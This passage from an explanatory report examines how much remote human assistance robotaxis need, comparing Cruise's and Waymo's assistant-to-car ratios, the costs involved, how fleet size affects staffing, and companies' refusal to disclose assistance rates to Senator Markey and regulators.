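Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Hawkins that frequent remote assistance was one of "many hidden challenges to the business model". He thought that until companies could do without it, they had a highly automated system with periodic human help, not the autonomous taxi service they had dreamed of. Rajkumar, who thought each car might need its own remote operator, added that the operator probably earned more than a cab driver. But at Cruise's stated ratio of one assistant to 15–20 cars, an assistant paid twice as much as a driver would cost 10 to 13% as much per car.

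Templeton took the opposite view in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*, writing that frequent requests for help don't "hurt commercial viability". A rough estimate supports him, at least on the cost of the assistants. Suppose an assistant costs $30 an hour, including overheads. At one assistant per 15–20 cars, that is $1.50 to $2 per car per hour, or 15 to 20 cents a mile at 10 mph. Assistance for a three-mile ride would cost 45 to 60 cents, and somewhat more counting the empty miles between passengers. Cruise charged an average of $10.50 a ride in San Francisco, so halving the assistance would have saved it 2 or 3% of the fare.

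The whole team was also cheap compared with Cruise's losses. For 400 cars, keeping 20 to 27 assistants on duty around the clock would cost $5 million to $7 million a year at the same rate. Cruise lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, according to *GM boss Mary Barra's high-tech bet unraveling after Kyle Vogt departs* (Hetzner, 2023). Scott reported that Cruise had partly blamed high labour costs for losing $5 million a day in the second quarter of 2022, but the remote assistants can't have accounted for much of that loss.

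The rest of the operations staff were a bigger expense than the remote assistants. DSHR's Blog estimated that, with 1.5 workers per car, a robotaxi would cost $162 a day more than an Uber driver. Like Marcus, the post mistakenly called these workers "remote drivers" who would cost more than the drivers they replaced. At the blog's pay rate of $18 an hour, one remote assistant per 15–20 cars costs $22 to $29 per car per day, which alone would leave the robotaxi slightly cheaper than the Uber driver. The other 1.2 or 1.3 workers per car would add more than $170 a day, making the robotaxi much more expensive.

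The blog also argued that nearly all the interventions must have been remote help, because a car needs fuel or cleaning only about once every 40 miles. This argument is right about the number of interventions but misleading about the labour. Over 40 miles, a Cruise car would have had about nine remote assistance sessions. If they averaged 32 to 65 seconds, as Vogt's figures imply, they took five to ten minutes in total, and cleaning the car once could easily take as long.

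Vogt was probably right that cutting remote assistance further would have saved Cruise little. But that did not make the business viable, because the cars still needed cleaning and charging, which better driving software would not have reduced.

### Why would a larger fleet need fewer assistants per car?

A large pool of assistants can answer as quickly as a small one with less idle time per assistant. In a large fleet, a burst of requests in one neighbourhood is more likely to coincide with a quiet spell in another, so the total number of requests varies less relative to its size.

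If cars ask for help independently, the typical variation in the number of open sessions is about the square root of the average. Call centres often use a rule of thumb based on this, which is to staff for the average plus twice its square root. About 3 or 4% of requests would then find every assistant busy. If each car spends 3% of its time in a session, the rule gives:

| Cars in driverless operation | Average open sessions | Assistants on duty | Cars per assistant |
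|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 400 | 12 | 19 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 76 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 335 | 30 |

Vogt's forecast therefore had a sound basis. However, most of the gain from pooling comes while the fleet is small. If cars spend 3% of their time in sessions, one assistant can cover at most about 33 of them, however large the pool. Raising that limit requires less frequent or shorter sessions.

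This puts Vogt's two claims in some tension. A small fleet needs so many spare assistants that reducing the workload saves relatively few of them. A very large fleet needs few spares for its size, so its staffing depends almost entirely on how much help the cars need. With 10,000 cars, cutting assisted time from 3% to 1.5% would reduce the number of assistants on duty from 335 to 175. If Cruise had grown as Vogt hoped, reducing assisted time would have become more valuable, although he thought it hardly worthwhile.

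Pooling also works less well when one event affects many cars. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic signals and left Waymo cars stopped in the road. The cars eventually finished their trips, and Waymo later updated its software. Adding cars in the same city doesn't protect against this, because they all meet the dark signals together. It helps more to operate in several cities, so that assistants can switch from a quiet city to the affected one.

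### Cruise never tested the forecast

Cruise's fleet began to shrink before the suspension. In August 2023, after a collision with a fire truck and several incidents of blocked traffic, Cruise agreed with the California DMV to halve the number of cars it ran. Vogt resigned that November, two weeks after posting his forecast.

GM kept trying to restart Cruise's operations for another year. On 22 October 2024, Mathews (2024) reported that GM was cutting costs as it did so, and that Mary Barra was considering outside investment. Cruise had just lost $435 million in a quarter, down from $791 million a year earlier. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. (The California State Assembly paper dates the announcement to October, which is hard to reconcile with Mathews's report.) According to the same paper, the company confirmed in February 2025 that the passenger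 service would not return. GM still uses the technology in Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system for private cars.

### What do Waymo's figures show?

In February 2026, Waymo published the number of its remote assistants for the first time. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week.

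Waymo's figure of 70 remote assistants works out to one for every 43 cars, compared with Cruise's one for every 15 to 20. *Waymo reveals key stat*, a passage from the newsletter Understanding AI republished by Human Progress, describes 70 as "surprisingly small" and as having big implications for Waymo's commercial viability.

But the two ratios are based on different sets of cars. Cruise's ratio applied "during driverless operations", whereas Waymo's 3,000 vehicles include those that are charging, being cleaned or parked. A commenter on Hacker News (2026) pointed this out and used the weekly mileage to estimate how many cars each assistant covered. Assuming an average speed of 25 mph, the commenter got at least 14, which is no better than Cruise's ratio.

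The result depends heavily on the speed, which Waymo did not give. At 12 mph, four million miles take about 333,000 hours, so an average of 1,980 cars are driving at any moment, or 28 per assistant. Seventy assistants supply 11,760 hours of work a week. If each handles one car at a time and never has a free moment, they can assist cars for at most 3.5% of driving time:

| Assumed average speed | Cars driving at once | Driving cars per assistant | Most time cars could be assisted |
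|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2,380 | 34 | 2.9% |
| 12 mph | 1,980 | 28 | 3.5% |
| 15 mph | 1,590 | 23 | 4.4% |
| 20 mph | 1,190 | 17 | 5.9% |
| 25 mph | 950 | 14 | 7.4% |

The true speed may well be above 12 mph. Waymo's vehicles each average about 190 miles a day, which would take nearly 16 hours at 12 mph. That is a lot of driving for a car that also needs time for charging and cleaning and gets few riders overnight. At about 17 mph, Waymo's ratio would fall to one assistant per 20 driving cars, the upper end of Cruise's range.

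Waymo's staffing doesn't show that its cars need less help than Cruise's did. If its cars average 12 mph, they could be getting help about 2.8% of the time, near the middle of Vogt's range, and its 70 assistants would still have enough slack to answer promptly. The cars could also be getting help 0.5% of the time, with the assistants mostly waiting. Some assistants also do other work, such as dealing with emergency responders and the aftermath of collisions.

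The figures are consistent with Vogt's forecast. Waymo's fleet was 7.5 times the size of Cruise's, but it had only about three times as many assistants on duty. If both companies' cars needed help 3% of the time, then with pooling alone, 2,000 driving cars would need about 76 assistants, close to the number Waymo has. But the two companies differ in their software, cities and ways of organizing the work, so a proper test would follow one company's ratio as its fleet grew. Waymo did not publish an earlier figure.

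The 70 assistants are also only a small part of Waymo's operations staff, the company wrote to Senator Markey. It listed mechanics, security guards, cleaners and electricians among the others but did not say how many there were, so nobody outside Waymo can compare its operations staffing with Cruise's 1.5 workers per car.

### Why did companies withhold the rate of assistance?

In letters dated 3 February 2026, Markey asked seven companies how many remote assistance sessions they had per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions led a person to change the car's driving plan. Answers to both questions would have shown whether Vogt's figures were typical. The companies withheld them and gave different reasons for doing so.

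The self-driving truck company Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies" and that it was confident in its procedures (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Nuro was worried about security, privacy, and commercial secrets. Tesla did not answer the question and cited trade secrets in general terms. Motional and Zoox described how their systems worked but gave no rate.

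May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, objected in its letter to Markey that its rate kept changing as the technology improved, and that without a standard definition the companies' numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". It has a point, since one company might count every request while another counts only those that a person answers. A truck on a motorway also meets fewer double-parked vans than a taxi in San Francisco. But companies could address much of this by publishing their definitions with their numbers. Answers to Markey's question about sessions that changed the driving plan would also have separated real help from precautionary requests.

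Waymo argued that the raw number of requests was "not material" to how well its system performed, because the system resolved a "vast majority" of them before an assistant answered. This is a stronger version of Vogt's claim about Cruise and just as hard to check. If Waymo's claim is true, the number of requests would exaggerate the cars' dependence on people, but Waymo could correct that impression by publishing the share that people answered. Waymo considered this information a trade secret that could help competitors judge its engineering progress. It also called its ratio of operators to vehicles confidential, though it gave both the number of assistants and the size of the fleet in the same letter.

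Waymo wrote in its reply that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests for remote help per mile, and that it expected this to continue. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026. If its other requests had stayed equally common, the total would have fallen by nearly 90%, but Motional gave only percentages, so the other requests might have grown.

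Zoox described an alternative to keeping spare staff. It tracks how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, calls in more people or moves sessions to another centre. A company that does this can run with fewer assistants per car than Cruise did, but passengers may wait longer for a ride when the assistants are busy.

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work for outside contractors in the Philippines. Waymo explained this as part of providing support around the clock, but wages there are presumably lower too, so remote assistance could become cheaper even if cars needed just as much of it.

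### Do any rules now require disclosure?

California overhauled its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists licensing, permit and training standards for remote assistants. Companies must also report collisions, system failures, hard braking, mileage and "vehicle immobilizations". The listed reporting requirements do not include how often remote assistants help.

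The immobilization reports come closest. They cover driverless cars that stop in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves them or drives them, either in person or remotely. Companies must state how long each car was stuck and what they tried before a person took over, so the DMV will learn about some cases in which remote assistance failed. But a stop doesn't count as an immobilization if a remote assistant's advice gets the car moving again, however long the session takes. A company whose cars constantly need help could therefore report very few immobilizations if its assistants were good at their jobs.

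The same rules abolished California's disengagement reports, which covered only cars on testing permits. The DMV's changes did not affect the requirements of the Public Utilities Commission, which separately regulates robotaxi services, as the law firm Covington explained in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Senator Edward J. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Zoox is a partial exception, because it told Markey that its federal exemption to run purpose-built robotaxis came with training and reporting requirements. On 31 March 2026, Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the industry's practices and said he was working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. By July the Trump administration was developing its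 own safety requirements, which Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described as covering how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Such a rule could make the cars safer without revealing how often they request remote assistance.
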